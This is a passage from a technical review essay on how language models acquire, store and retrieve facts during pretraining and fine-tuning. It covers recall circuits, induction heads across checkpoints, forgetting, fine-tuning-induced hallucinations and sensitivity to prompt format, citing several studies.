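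A warm-up on biographies might work partly in this way. The test pairs people with templates that the model has already seen with other people, so practice on a subset could teach it how to answer in each template. The gain would then come from better extraction of facts and not only from faster storage.

*Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) gives a rival explanation that doesn't involve a circuit, and attributes the speedup from repeating smaller datasets to sampling biases. A small random sample has accidental regularities that the full distribution lacks, and these may give gradient descent a useful signal early in training. The transfer from the warm-up group to everyone else is harder to explain this way, unless what the model learns from those regularities is reusable.

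### Rare items in small models

The trade-off in the biography experiments suggests that a model learns rare people late. A small model may never learn them. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained simple networks of different widths on 32 regression tasks with unequal frequencies. They proved that a network with room for $N$ features keeps those with the largest product of how often the task occurs and how much the feature contributes to it. A narrow network therefore leaves out features for rare tasks, even though it could learn any one of the tasks if trained on it alone.

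To see how networks forget a rare task, the researchers withheld it for 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch but forgot it before the next, because updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks retained part of what they learned and built on it with the next batch. Once a network has learned its common tasks well, their gradients become too small to overwrite the rare features.

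The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted two artificial tasks, modular addition and comparing two tokens according to a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples of them were rare. Longer gaps between examples raised the loss when the total number of examples was held constant.

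Neither task is factual recall, since a rule connects the examples and the test used pairs absent from training. Individual facts have no such rule, so long gaps between appearances might harm their recall at least as much. With an exponent of 0.8, the rarest of 64,000 people appears about once every 2,300 steps, compared with every 500 under uniform sampling. A temporary warm-up avoids such gaps after it ends, which is a reason to prefer it to a permanent imbalance, particularly in small models.

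In natural text, though, frequency only partly determines which facts a model learns and retains. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining in intervals of 20,000 steps. The models forgot some facts that had occurred over 1,000 times in an interval, and learned some that had occurred 10 times or fewer.

### Choosing early data for a circuit

The experiments so far change how often things appear. Another approach keeps the data the same but changes the order, so that texts likely to build a particular circuit come first. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Should Data Teach?* for the induction-style circuit behind copying from context. They estimated how strongly each training text influences chosen attention heads, then moved the highest-ranked texts into the first 1.2 billion tokens of training. The remaining texts followed in the usual way.

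Their main comparison was between two 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in different orders. The model that trained on the selected texts first reached the other's final validation score after 82 billion tokens and stayed ahead to the end. Loss usually changes slowly that late in training, so a lead of 18 billion tokens can correspond to a small difference in quality. They ran each order only once at this length, but the reordered data also did better in three pairs of runs that stopped at 3 billion tokens.

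Here the researchers did check whether the circuit formed earlier. Heads that find the matching token developed sooner with the reordered data, while the step that links each token to its predecessor was already usable in both models. Ranking texts by their influence on the matching heads while the circuit was forming worked better than ranking them by their influence once it was finished. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 2.6 percent lower after 1.2 billion tokens.

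All of this concerns in-context recall. In a smaller model, reordering the data improved predictions on mathematics and code but not on web text. When the researchers asked about facts from the web texts, models trained in either order answered much better with the relevant passage in the prompt. Both could therefore read an answer from context but lacked the stored fact, which a copying circuit cannot supply.

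Chen and colleagues therefore also tested whether early circuit training helps a model store facts later. They trained two models of 350 million parameters on 3 billion tokens, one with the texts in ordinary order and one with the selected texts first. They then trained both on 1,280 real facts, presented 19 times each as questions and answers. On 640 of these facts, tested without a supporting passage, this training lowered the loss per answer token from 6.025 to 4.426 in the ordinary model and from 5.995 to 4.346 in the other. Early circuit training appeared to add 0.05 to an improvement of about 1.6.

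That is a small effect from a single pair of runs, and the choice of facts may have biased the comparison. The researchers selected facts that the ordinary model could not answer without help, which gave the other model an advantage before the teaching began. The paper also reports nine losses for each model to six decimal places, and all nine differences between the models are exact multiples of 0.001, such as 0.030000 before the facts were taught and 0.080000 afterwards. Two separately trained models would almost never produce that pattern by chance. Until someone explains or reproduces these figures, they are poor evidence that a circuit for copying from context makes facts easier to store.

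## Watching real models through their checkpoints

A model trained on web text learns facts alongside much else, so its recall circuit might form without the visible pause seen in the biography experiments. Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining, which researchers can search for a pause. The clearest sign would be a period when the loss on attributes stays at the no-knowledge baseline while attention to subjects improves. Checkpoint studies have so far examined this indirectly, by tracking accuracy, the components involved in recall, or heads that copy from the prompt, and several start only after tens of billions of tokens of training.

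### The first few billion tokens

In Gopalani and Hu's toy models, the internal vectors became nearly parallel during the plateau. To check whether this also happens in language models at the very start of pretraining, they gave 100 science questions to Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, let each model generate eight tokens, and compared the final-layer vectors behind those tokens. Before training, the average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65. Within a few steps it rose above 0.9, and many of the outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and 0.43 at step 600. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) puts this model's first 10,000 steps at 42 billion tokens, so the vectors were nearly parallel after about 0.6 billion tokens, and this alignment was mostly gone after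 about 2.5 billion.

This looks like the toy plateau, but it probably belongs to an earlier stage than the plateau in factual recall. A model that repeats line breaks has learned little more than which tokens are common, while a model on the biography plateau at least answers birthplace questions with the name of a city. Gopalani and Hu did not measure attention or factual recall in these models.

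### Tracing recall through OLMo-7B

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied factual recall itself in OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They examined 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens, and the final model after 2.7 trillion. Their test set has 160 facts in ten relations. Three ask for a person's name (an author, a film director or a chief executive). The researchers group the other seven together; most ask for places, but the group also includes sports and official languages.

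Patching is expensive to repeat at 40 checkpoints of a large model, and it has nothing to recover when a model answers every prompt alike. Hakimi and colleagues therefore used information flow routes, which work backwards from a prediction:

1. Run the model on one sentence and take the final residual stream at the position that predicts the next token.
2. Split this vector into the contributions that add up to it, and score each contribution by how close it comes to the sum.
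3. Keep the connections whose score exceeds a threshold and drop the rest.
4. Repeat the procedure for every component and position still connected, layer by layer, back to the embeddings.

As an invented example of the scoring, suppose the vector (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1). Its length, measured by adding the absolute values of its entries, is 4. The first part differs from the sum by 1 and the second by 3. Subtracting these differences from 4 gives scores of 3 and 1, or 75 and 25 percent of the importance.

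The method needs no second prompt and works even when the model's answer is wrong, which makes it suitable for early checkpoints. But a component scores highly if it adds a lot to the stream, whether or not what it adds supports the right answer. Nobody has removed these components to see whether recall gets worse. The method also doesn't apply to Pythia, whose blocks compute attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel.

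Hakimi and colleagues then sorted the heads into four roles, according to which tokens' routes they appear in. A head qualifies for a role if it appears in the routes of more than 10 percent of the relevant tokens. If it qualifies for several roles, it is counted only under the broadest.

| Role | Relevant tokens | Heads at first | Heads at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | All tokens of all test sentences | 94 | 233 |
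| Entity | Subjects and answers | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | Answers within one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | The answer to one fact | 11 | 99 |
| Total, out of 1,024 | | 113 | 423 |

(The entity figures are the totals minus the other roles.) The share of active heads that were general fell from 83 to 55 percent. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model first relies on broadly useful heads and specializes later. This fits the theoretical picture in which a model learns about relations before subjects, but only loosely, because a head counts as "general" here if it is often active, whatever its function.

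The fact-answer heads changed most. Their overlap between the last of the 40 checkpoints and the finished model was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less striking given that 1.9 trillion tokens, more than two thirds of the training, separate the two. The definition also makes the role unstable. Each relation has 12 to 20 facts, so if answers are single tokens, a head that appears for one fact in a relation is a fact-answer head, and in nearly every relation a second fact is enough to make it a relation-answer head. Hakimi and colleagues report that moderate changes to their threshold don't alter the overall trends. Even so, I would not infer much from this turnover about how individual facts are stored.

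The 32 feed-forward layers looked steadier. All of them contributed throughout, and most kept the general role, although many moved to the relation-answer role around the seventh and eighth checkpoints, when accuracy passed 80 percent. The middle and upper layers hardly changed roles. Hakimi and colleagues warn that the method may exaggerate this stability. They set a much higher threshold for feed-forward layers (90 percent), and a layer with many neurons will look general even if its individual neurons are specialized.

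Accuracy on the place group reached 80 percent at the fifth checkpoint, after about 105 billion tokens. The name group reached it at the fourteenth, after about 290 billion. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names are harder because the training data contain so many prominent people. Names may also be harder because they occur less often. By the researchers' counts, the subjects and answers in the place group occur about 92,000 times each on average, and those in the name group about 2,000 times. If every fact needed a fixed number of occurrences, the names should have taken about 46 times as long as the places, but they took less than three times as long. This comparison is rough because the counts cover each entity separately, not how often subject and answer occur together. The researchers also kept only facts that the finished model answers with more than 75 percent probability, which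 excludes the rare facts it never learned and makes the names look easier than they are.

None of this shows a plateau, though one result may be a trace of one. At the first checkpoint, the correct official language was among the model's top ten candidates for every country tested, but it didn't rank first for all of them until the fourth checkpoint. Hakimi and colleagues infer that the model recognized the answers early but still had to learn to rank them. A model that had learned only which languages are common official languages could produce much the same result. Comparing the loss with a no-knowledge baseline for each relation would help distinguish these explanations.

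The larger problem is the starting point of 20 billion tokens, because OLMo-7B could have formed its attention patterns for recall long before then. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, induction heads had formed by about 5 billion tokens. The main biography run covered about two million biographies, or only 0.2 billion tokens if each has 100 tokens. OLMo-7B's developers saved a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens from the start, so researchers could still examine part of the training before 20 billion tokens.

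*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reaches further back and follows features rather than the heads and layers that Hakimi and colleagues follow. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints, so researchers can compare the features over time. The paper applies crosscoders to Pythia after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. A feature for the word ending "-ists", for instance, had 45 percent of its measured effect at the first checkpoint, 41 percent at the second and 14 percent at the last. Such features concern language, so they can't show when the recall circuit forms. The same comparison on people's names might show whether features for individuals appear later than features for types of answer.

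### Copying heads form early, then change

Heads that copy from the prompt are easier to follow than recall heads, because researchers know what their attention should look like. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked them in three models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks.

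The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. In each sequence, a token A comes before a token B, and A appears again at the end. An induction head should then attend to B. Xu divides each head's attention to B by a baseline for evenly spread attention and counts the head as part of the circuit if the ratio is at least 50, meaning roughly a sixth to a fifth of its attention goes to B. The cutoff matters a good deal, since Xu's earlier paper on the method found that Pythia 1B has three such heads at a ratio of 50 but six at 30, and that the larger group accounts for the full effect on copying.

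| Model | Final induction heads | Two thirds of them present by | All present by | Overlap of first and final circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 6 billion tokens (2% of training) | 80 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 10 billion (0.3%) | 3,048 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 41 billion (0.8%) | 1,677 billion | 0.29 |

(The OLMoE entry must be approximate, because two thirds of four heads is not a whole number.) Most of the final heads appear very early, yet the first circuit and the final one share only about a third of their combined heads. In OLMo, the overlap is low largely because Xu dates the first circuit to the earliest checkpoint at which any head passes the test. OLMo lost no heads after that, so its first circuit was simply incomplete. The other two models did replace heads. In OLMoE, the ratios of the two strongest early induction heads fell from 165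 and 156 to 3 and 1.

Xu then removed the heads that had lost the pattern. In Pythia they had turned into attention sinks, heads that direct most of their attention to the first token of the text, and removing them from the finished model did no harm. One of the OLMoE heads had instead begun to attend to the earlier copy of the current token, which is another step in copying. Removing that head alone lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, from a baseline of less than 5 percent. A head can therefore lose the expected attention pattern and remain part of the circuit. Measurements of attention to names in the biography models could miss a similar change.

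Xu also found an early sign that induction heads are forming. He estimated the number of directions in which each head's output varies across sequences. In Pythia's strongest final induction head, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's ratio was still below 4 at 1.1 billion tokens and had passed 50 by 6.3 billion. All ten final induction heads he examined showed the rise before or when they passed the test. Heads with other functions show it too, so the rise indicates that a head is specializing but not which function it will have.

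Each model comes from a single training run, and all of these heads serve in-context recall. Still, the results suggest that focused attention can form early on natural text, again around or before the point where the OLMo-7B measurements begin.

### Small gains, partly forgotten

If the attention patterns for recall keep improving during pretraining, later checkpoints should learn a new fact faster than earlier ones. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had already run a relevant experiment. They resumed pretraining OLMo models from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and added passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars, to the ordinary training data. In two of their three conditions, the model saw each passage ten times, 100 steps apart, word for word in one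 condition and paraphrased in the other.

Each exposure brought a small gain. The fraction of that gain that remained fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so forgetting was fastest at first. Exact repetition produced larger gains than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, and the two ended up at a similar level.

Later checkpoints gained no more from an exposure than earlier ones, although the 7-billion-parameter model gained more than the 1-billion one. The recall circuit may already have been complete at these checkpoints, but the result would be the same if the circuit had never limited learning. The only hint in favour of the first explanation is that learning was much less stable at the smaller model's earliest checkpoint. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain amount of pretraining before it can acquire facts reliably, and that smaller models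 may need more.

Forgetting alone can also produce a flat curve. If a fact reappears only after the gain from its last appearance has disappeared, the gains never add up. Chang and colleagues propose that this is why models fail to learn rare facts. A fact's probability may therefore stay low for a long time because the model's attention has yet to improve, or because the model forgets the fact between appearances.

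Studies of natural facts confirm that learning is uneven. *LMEnt* tested a 1-billion-parameter model during pretraining on Wikipedia. The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when its learning rate was lowest. Learning peaked in different intervals for facts about countries and facts about religions. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that a model may answer correctly at one point and wrongly after more training. It therefore measures recall as a function of how often the model has encountered a fact, rather than identifying when the fact was learned.

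The date also depends on what the model is asked to do. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which models could judge whether a statement of a new fact was true before they could produce the fact, and the loss curve did not show when this happened.

### Many plateaus under one smooth curve

The loss of a large language model usually declines smoothly, which seems to count against plateaus. But that loss is an average over everything the model is learning, and sudden changes at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that models learn discrete skills in order of how often the training data call for them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives a short version of the calculation. Let the $i$-th most common skill have a frequency proportional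 to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, and let each skill add to the loss in proportion to its frequency until the model learns it. After $n$ skills, the remaining loss is

$$\ell(n) \propto \sum_{i>n} i^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{n^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}$$

If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, the model learns the $n$-th skill at a time proportional to $n^{\alpha}$, and the loss falls as a power of time with exponent $-(\alpha-1)/\alpha$.

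With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the model has learned 10 skills at time 100 and 20 at time 400, and the remaining loss falls from 0.095 to 0.049. Quadrupling the training time roughly halves the loss, with no visible steps. But the model makes no progress on the 50th skill until time 2,500, then learns it all at once. By then that skill accounts for only about 2 percent of the remaining loss, too little to notice in the total.

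Even a plateau shared by all facts could be hard to see in the overall loss on web text, because most tokens there have nothing to do with facts.

Real models show flat stretches in individual abilities. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* tested OLMo-2 1B on prompts in which no label occurs twice. The finished model usually gives no label on these prompts. At the first three checkpoints, from 21 to 315 billion tokens, it gave one on 60 to 73 percent of them. By 839 billion tokens, this had fallen to 13 percent. Each test used only thirty prompts and there were few checkpoints, so it is unclear how abrupt the change was.

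Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for finding such changes without choosing an ability in advance. They divide the loss in two ways, by example and by direction in the space of the model's weights. For an example $x$ and a direction $b$, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

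plus a correction for curvature. The first factor is how sensitive the example's loss is to that direction, and the second is how far training moved along it. The researchers choose directions in which the loss curves most strongly, add up the changes over time, and group examples whose curves have similar shapes.

They first tried this on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but not the cases that require carrying a one, which made up at most 51 percent of any group. With the division by direction, carrying cases made up 97 percent of one group. About 36 percent of the groups found this way changed most sharply after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

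They then trained a three-layer model of 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. The groups in this model mostly reflected grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and none of the reported examples is a fact about an individual. Larger models are difficult to analyze this way because finding the directions takes a lot of computation and the method needs closely spaced checkpoints.

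A sharp change along one direction is also weaker evidence than a sharp change in what the model can do. Movement in other directions can cancel it, which keeps an example's total loss smooth. Some of the groups on Wikipedia were near mirror images, with one group's loss rising along a direction while the other's fell. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that even a clear transition on a whole task doesn't show whether the model acquired one reusable computation or several partial ones together. This matters for factual recall because the question is whether learning every fact depends on the same attention patterns forming first. Sorting thousands of noisy curves by shape will also produce some groups that appear to jump.

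A better test would fix the groups of facts beforehand. The models released with *LMEnt* would suit this test because they come with a checkpoint for roughly every 33 million tokens and an index of where each subject and answer occur together. One could group facts by relation and frequency, calculate a no-knowledge baseline for each relation, and check whether the attribute loss plateaus at that baseline. If all facts face the same obstacle, rare and common facts should start to leave their baselines at about the same time. If each fact has its own threshold, the common ones should leave much earlier. The test would work best on fairly common facts, because these models answer only about 7 percent of the questions in a standard set dominated by rare facts.

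## Teaching new facts after the circuit has formed

If a model develops a general way to retrieve facts during the plateau, it should later be able to learn about new people without developing it again. One way to check is to freeze the attention layers of a trained model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, while updating different parts of the network. They also tested the model on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

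| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in the fine-tuning data | Known facts left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |

The model learned almost as many new facts with its attention weights frozen as with all weights trainable, so its pretrained attention layers were good enough for facts it had never seen. Their patterns could still shift a little, since queries and keys depend on the feed-forward layers' outputs. When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned almost no new facts. This probably reflects how pretraining had already divided the work between attention and feed-forward layers. It can't be a general limit of attention, because the transformer of Palit and colleagues stored facts without any feed-forward layers.

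The last column shows the percentage of left-out facts that the model kept. It kept 95.8 percent when it learned only from questions it could already answer, but only 78 percent when it learned the new facts.

### Confident answers about unknown people

Zucchet and colleagues found a related problem before any fine-tuning. Throughout training, they tested their biography model on 16,000 people who were not in its data. For these people, the model could do no better than predict each answer according to how common it is, which would keep the loss at the no-knowledge baseline. But the loss rose above that baseline shortly after the plateau, just as the model began to learn about the people in its data.

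A loss above the baseline means the model is confident and wrong. If it gives 90 percent probability to one wrong university and divides the rest evenly among the other 199, the right one gets 0.05 percent. The loss is then 7.6, compared with 5.3 for an even guess across all 200. The model was still less confident about people it hadn't been trained on than about those it had, so its confidence gives some indication of whether a person was in the training data.

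These errors may be a side effect of the recall circuit. During the plateau, the model mostly ignores names, so it handles unfamiliar people correctly. Once it starts using names, it uses unfamiliar ones too, and an associative memory returns an output for any input. With 64,000 people and 1,000 surnames, each surname belongs to about 64 people in the training data, and first and middle names recur just as often. An unfamiliar name therefore resembles many stored ones, and the model has no separate step to check whether the full name appeared in training.

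### New facts damage old ones

Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had learned about 64,000 people on biographies of new people only. Its performance on the original people collapsed within roughly a hundred steps, when it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. At the default batch size, a hundred steps cover about three biographies for each of 4,000 new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The loss on the original people came close to the no-knowledge baseline, although the model still got some of their attributes right.

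With longer training, the model did learn the new people. It started slowly because it began above the baseline and had to unlearn its confident wrong answers. This slow start resembles the earlier plateau, which occurred because attention didn't yet focus on names.

The collapse could also happen if attention were disrupted while the facts stayed intact in the weights. To check, the researchers tracked name grouping, attention from the answer position to the name and to the surrounding text, and the overall concentration of attention. All of these stayed very stable in the run they examined, which had 4,000 new people.

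The researchers then reproduced the damage in a network without attention. It had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and learned to assign one of 30 labels to each of 8,192 random vectors. Training it on new vectors quickly damaged the old associations, much as in the biography model. Overwriting in a feed-forward memory is therefore enough to cause such a collapse, but it may not be the only cause in the transformer. A more direct test would be to put the original feed-forward layers back into the fine-tuned model and measure how many facts it can recall again.

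Mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data reduced the final damage and helped the model recover lost facts, but it didn't prevent the initial drop. The drop did not occur when the fine-tuning data covered people the model had seen only rarely, and accuracy on 120,000 rarely seen people rose from about 50 to almost 70 percent. So the harm comes from training on names the model has never seen, not from further training on facts in itself.

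Kaplan and colleagues explain why the damage reaches some facts and not others, using the same kind of associative memory as Nichani and colleagues. Suppose training teaches the model answer $a_j$ for a new subject $j$. To a first approximation, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for a stored subject $h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

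Here $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the internal vectors for the two subjects, $u_y$ is the output vector for $y$, and $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the subjects' vectors overlap. If a new place has a vector similar to Milan's, teaching the model that this place is in Greece also shifts its prediction for Milan towards Greece.

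They tested this by teaching the model the countries of invented places. Some had plausible names such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. With a million new places, plausible names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while identifiers reduced it by at most 4 points. With 10,000 places, they also tried two kinds of name in between. Accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points across the four kinds, ordered from least to most similar to real city names.

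The formula predicts this order but not the amounts. At the model's last layer, the average cosine similarity to real cities was 0.45 for identifiers and 0.71 for plausible names. A million identifiers did less harm than 10,000 plausible names, but the formula would predict more if these similarities were the overlaps it uses, because the identifiers' squared similarities add up to about 40 times as much. Much of the 0.45 may come from a component that all the vectors share, whatever they represent.

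The damage is also largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. The model then lost about 2 points on known facts instead of 15 and still learned nearly all the new ones.

### When attention moves away from the name

Other studies find that fine-tuning does change attention. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) analyzes a one-layer transformer that first learns facts and then has to answer questions in a new format. By the rule for attention scores derived earlier, training on well-stored facts shifts attention to the subject's name, while training on poorly stored facts shifts it to the question words. All questions about a relation share those words, so attention falls for every subject, including those whose facts are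 well stored. These facts remain in the value matrix, but the model no longer uses them.

To test this, Ghosal and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about well-known subjects and another on questions about obscure ones. Both sets of questions used the same relations and the same three answers (USA, soccer and actor). On test questions with different answers, the model trained on well-known subjects got 44.5 percent right, while the model trained on obscure subjects got 37.4 percent. The first model's attention to the subjects was also stronger.

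Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a similar pattern with invented people. When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half, and attention to names was also lower. When the researchers added questions about known people at the end of training, attention recovered and accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known people. Training on the same questions in random order helped less.

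This decline may differ from the stable attention in the biography model partly because of the baseline. Dang and colleagues compared their models with one fine-tuned on known people, which itself increases attention to names, so part of the measured decline may just be the absence of that increase. The format matters too. The biography model was still given the kinds of sentences it had trained on, whereas Dang and colleagues' models were learning to answer questions, which is the change of format that Ghosal and colleagues analyze. An established attention pattern may survive new names more easily than one that is still forming.

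Dang and colleagues also tried to show that the change in attention causes the errors, by penalizing changes in the outputs of the attention layers. Accuracy improved on the affected attribute and on a test of real-world facts, but on the real-world test, attention to the names fell even further. Reduced attention to names therefore can't fully explain the errors on that test.

### Circuits in continued pretraining

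Ou and colleagues looked for the recall circuit itself while pretrained models learned new facts. They continued training GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on biographies of 50,000 people, who appeared between 1 and 27 times each. Four fifths of the people were invented. The rest had real celebrities' names but invented attributes, and the models learned their attributes more easily.

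At each checkpoint, Ou and colleagues found a circuit with EAP-IG and measured how evenly importance was spread over its connections. Importance became concentrated in a few connections, quickly at first and then more slowly. The turning point came after 7 passes over the data in GPT-2 Small, 4 in GPT-2 Medium, and 1 in the two larger models. They call the period before this point "formation" and the period after it "optimization".

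Ou and colleagues also sorted attention heads by the source of their contribution to the answer. They called a head a mover head if at least ten times as much of its contribution came from the subject as from the relation, and a relation head if the ratio was reversed. During formation, mover heads increased from almost none and relation heads became rarer, mainly in the middle and upper layers. During optimization, the proportions hardly changed, but the circuits kept getting better at recall. They conclude that extraction develops first and that lower layers then enrich what the model stores about each subject.

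This matches the order in the biography model, where attention was largely in place before the feed-forward layers stored the facts. But GPT-2 may already have been able to extract facts at the start, when almost no heads counted as movers. A head counts as a mover only if what it reads from the subject promotes the right answer. Before the model has learned anything about an invented person, even a head that reads the name perfectly can't do this. The count therefore depends both on whether heads can extract facts and on whether the model has learned them.

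In GPT-2 Small, the researchers also tested how much the layout of the circuit matters. They took the sets of connections from four checkpoints (the first, one just before the turning point, one just after it, and the last) and imposed each on the model at every other checkpoint. They measured how often the first token of the right answer was among the top ten predictions. With all four layouts, performance was flat during formation and then rose. The two later layouts ended up 54 percent better on average than the two earlier ones.

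The flat stretch only partly resembles the plateau. During formation, the model and the circuits found at each checkpoint were improving, and only the circuits with imposed layouts stayed flat. Imposing the final layout also didn't help early on, whereas borrowed attention patterns helped the biography model from the start. The biography model could train its other weights to suit those patterns. Ou and colleagues changed only which connections were active, and the early weights could not yet use the final layout. There is also no baseline for a model that has learned only the relation. With 100 equally common answers, such a model would already have the right one in its top ten 10 percent of the time.

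When Ou and colleagues taught GPT-2 Small about another set of people, more than 60 percent of the circuit's connections changed. Attention may still have been stable, because a connection's score depends on what the connection carries and how much it affects the answer, so the score can change while the heads keep attending to the same tokens. The main GPT-2 runs also used a learning rate over 30 times that of Zucchet and colleagues' fine-tuning. If the follow-up used the same rate, it would probably cause more reorganization than their fine-tuning did.

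### The same facts, asked in different ways

A model can learn a new fact and still fail to retrieve it when the wording of the prompt changes. In Jang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals, two models had identical training on the new facts, but only the one that had practised other formats on earlier facts could complete "- Capital of X:". The other model's accuracy on that prompt stayed at zero even with four times as much training on the new facts. That model was right 94.8 percent of the time when the prompt ended in "is" instead of a colon, as in "- Capital of X is".

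This suggested that the problem lay in the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. Jang and colleagues ran the failing list prompt in Pythia-410M and replaced the residual stream at that position, at an early layer (layer 4), with one from a different prompt.

| Source of the new state | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| No replacement | 0% |
| Statement about the same country's capital | 96.3% |
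| Statement about another country's capital | 95.1% |
| Statement about a currency | 94.6% |
| "The weather today is" | 73.4% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% |

A hidden state taken from a prompt about another country can't contain the right capital, so the model must have had the fact but failed to retrieve it. In the reverse test, putting the list prompt's hidden state into the ordinary statement reduced accuracy from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. Replacing the hidden state at the country's name had no effect on the list prompt.

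At the first layer, the replacement amounts to changing the colon to "is". Two layers after the one in the table, states from the weather sentence restored only 2 percent of the answers, while states from a prompt about another country still restored 70 percent. So the state first carries little more than the last word of the prompt, and later also carries something about asking for a property of a named thing. Much of the effect lies along one direction in the state space. Jang and colleagues subtracted the average state for "The value of X:" from that for "The value of X is", and adding the difference raised accuracy on the list prompt from 0 to 92.1 percent.

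They then intervened while the model was learning the facts. They kept the training sentences the same but shifted the model's internal state before each answer towards the state produced by another format. They stopped shifting it after training. On "The capital of X:", a format whose state they had not used, accuracy was 94.3 percent, compared with 2.4 percent after ordinary training and 10 percent after random shifts. The formats they had used also all end in a colon, so this one was fairly similar. Even so, the result shows that how a model can later retrieve a fact depends partly on its internal state when it learned that fact.

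### How far route and content separate

The division holds well for new names in familiar sentences. A pretrained model can learn them with its attention weights frozen, and training damaged the biography model's old facts without much change in where the model attended. A model that learns to retrieve some facts in a new question format can also retrieve others in that format. When Jang and colleagues presented 5 percent of the new capitals in several formats, accuracy on the list prompt rose from 0 to 38.1 percent for capitals the model had seen only as statements. With 20 percent, it rose to 74.4 percent. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves a similar result for a simplified model. Fine-tuning doesn't have to revisit every fact, but it must cover enough of the ways the model originally encountered them.

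However, practice with other facts doesn't always help. It barely helped the model in *Physics of Language Models* that had seen only one fixed biography per person. That model had learned to tie the attributes to various parts of the surrounding text, so recall that starts from the name probably can't retrieve them.

Facts that a model recalls equally well can still differ in how usable they are. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave each answer of a known relation an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They taught models the labels for some places and tested them on others. Across 70 relations in eleven models, the labels carried over best when a linear probe could read the original answer from the subject's vector before fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.92 within each model, and 0.70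 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the relation, how many subjects and answers it had, and how common the subjects were. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that how a model stores a fact affects what later training can build on it, even when the model can already recall the fact.
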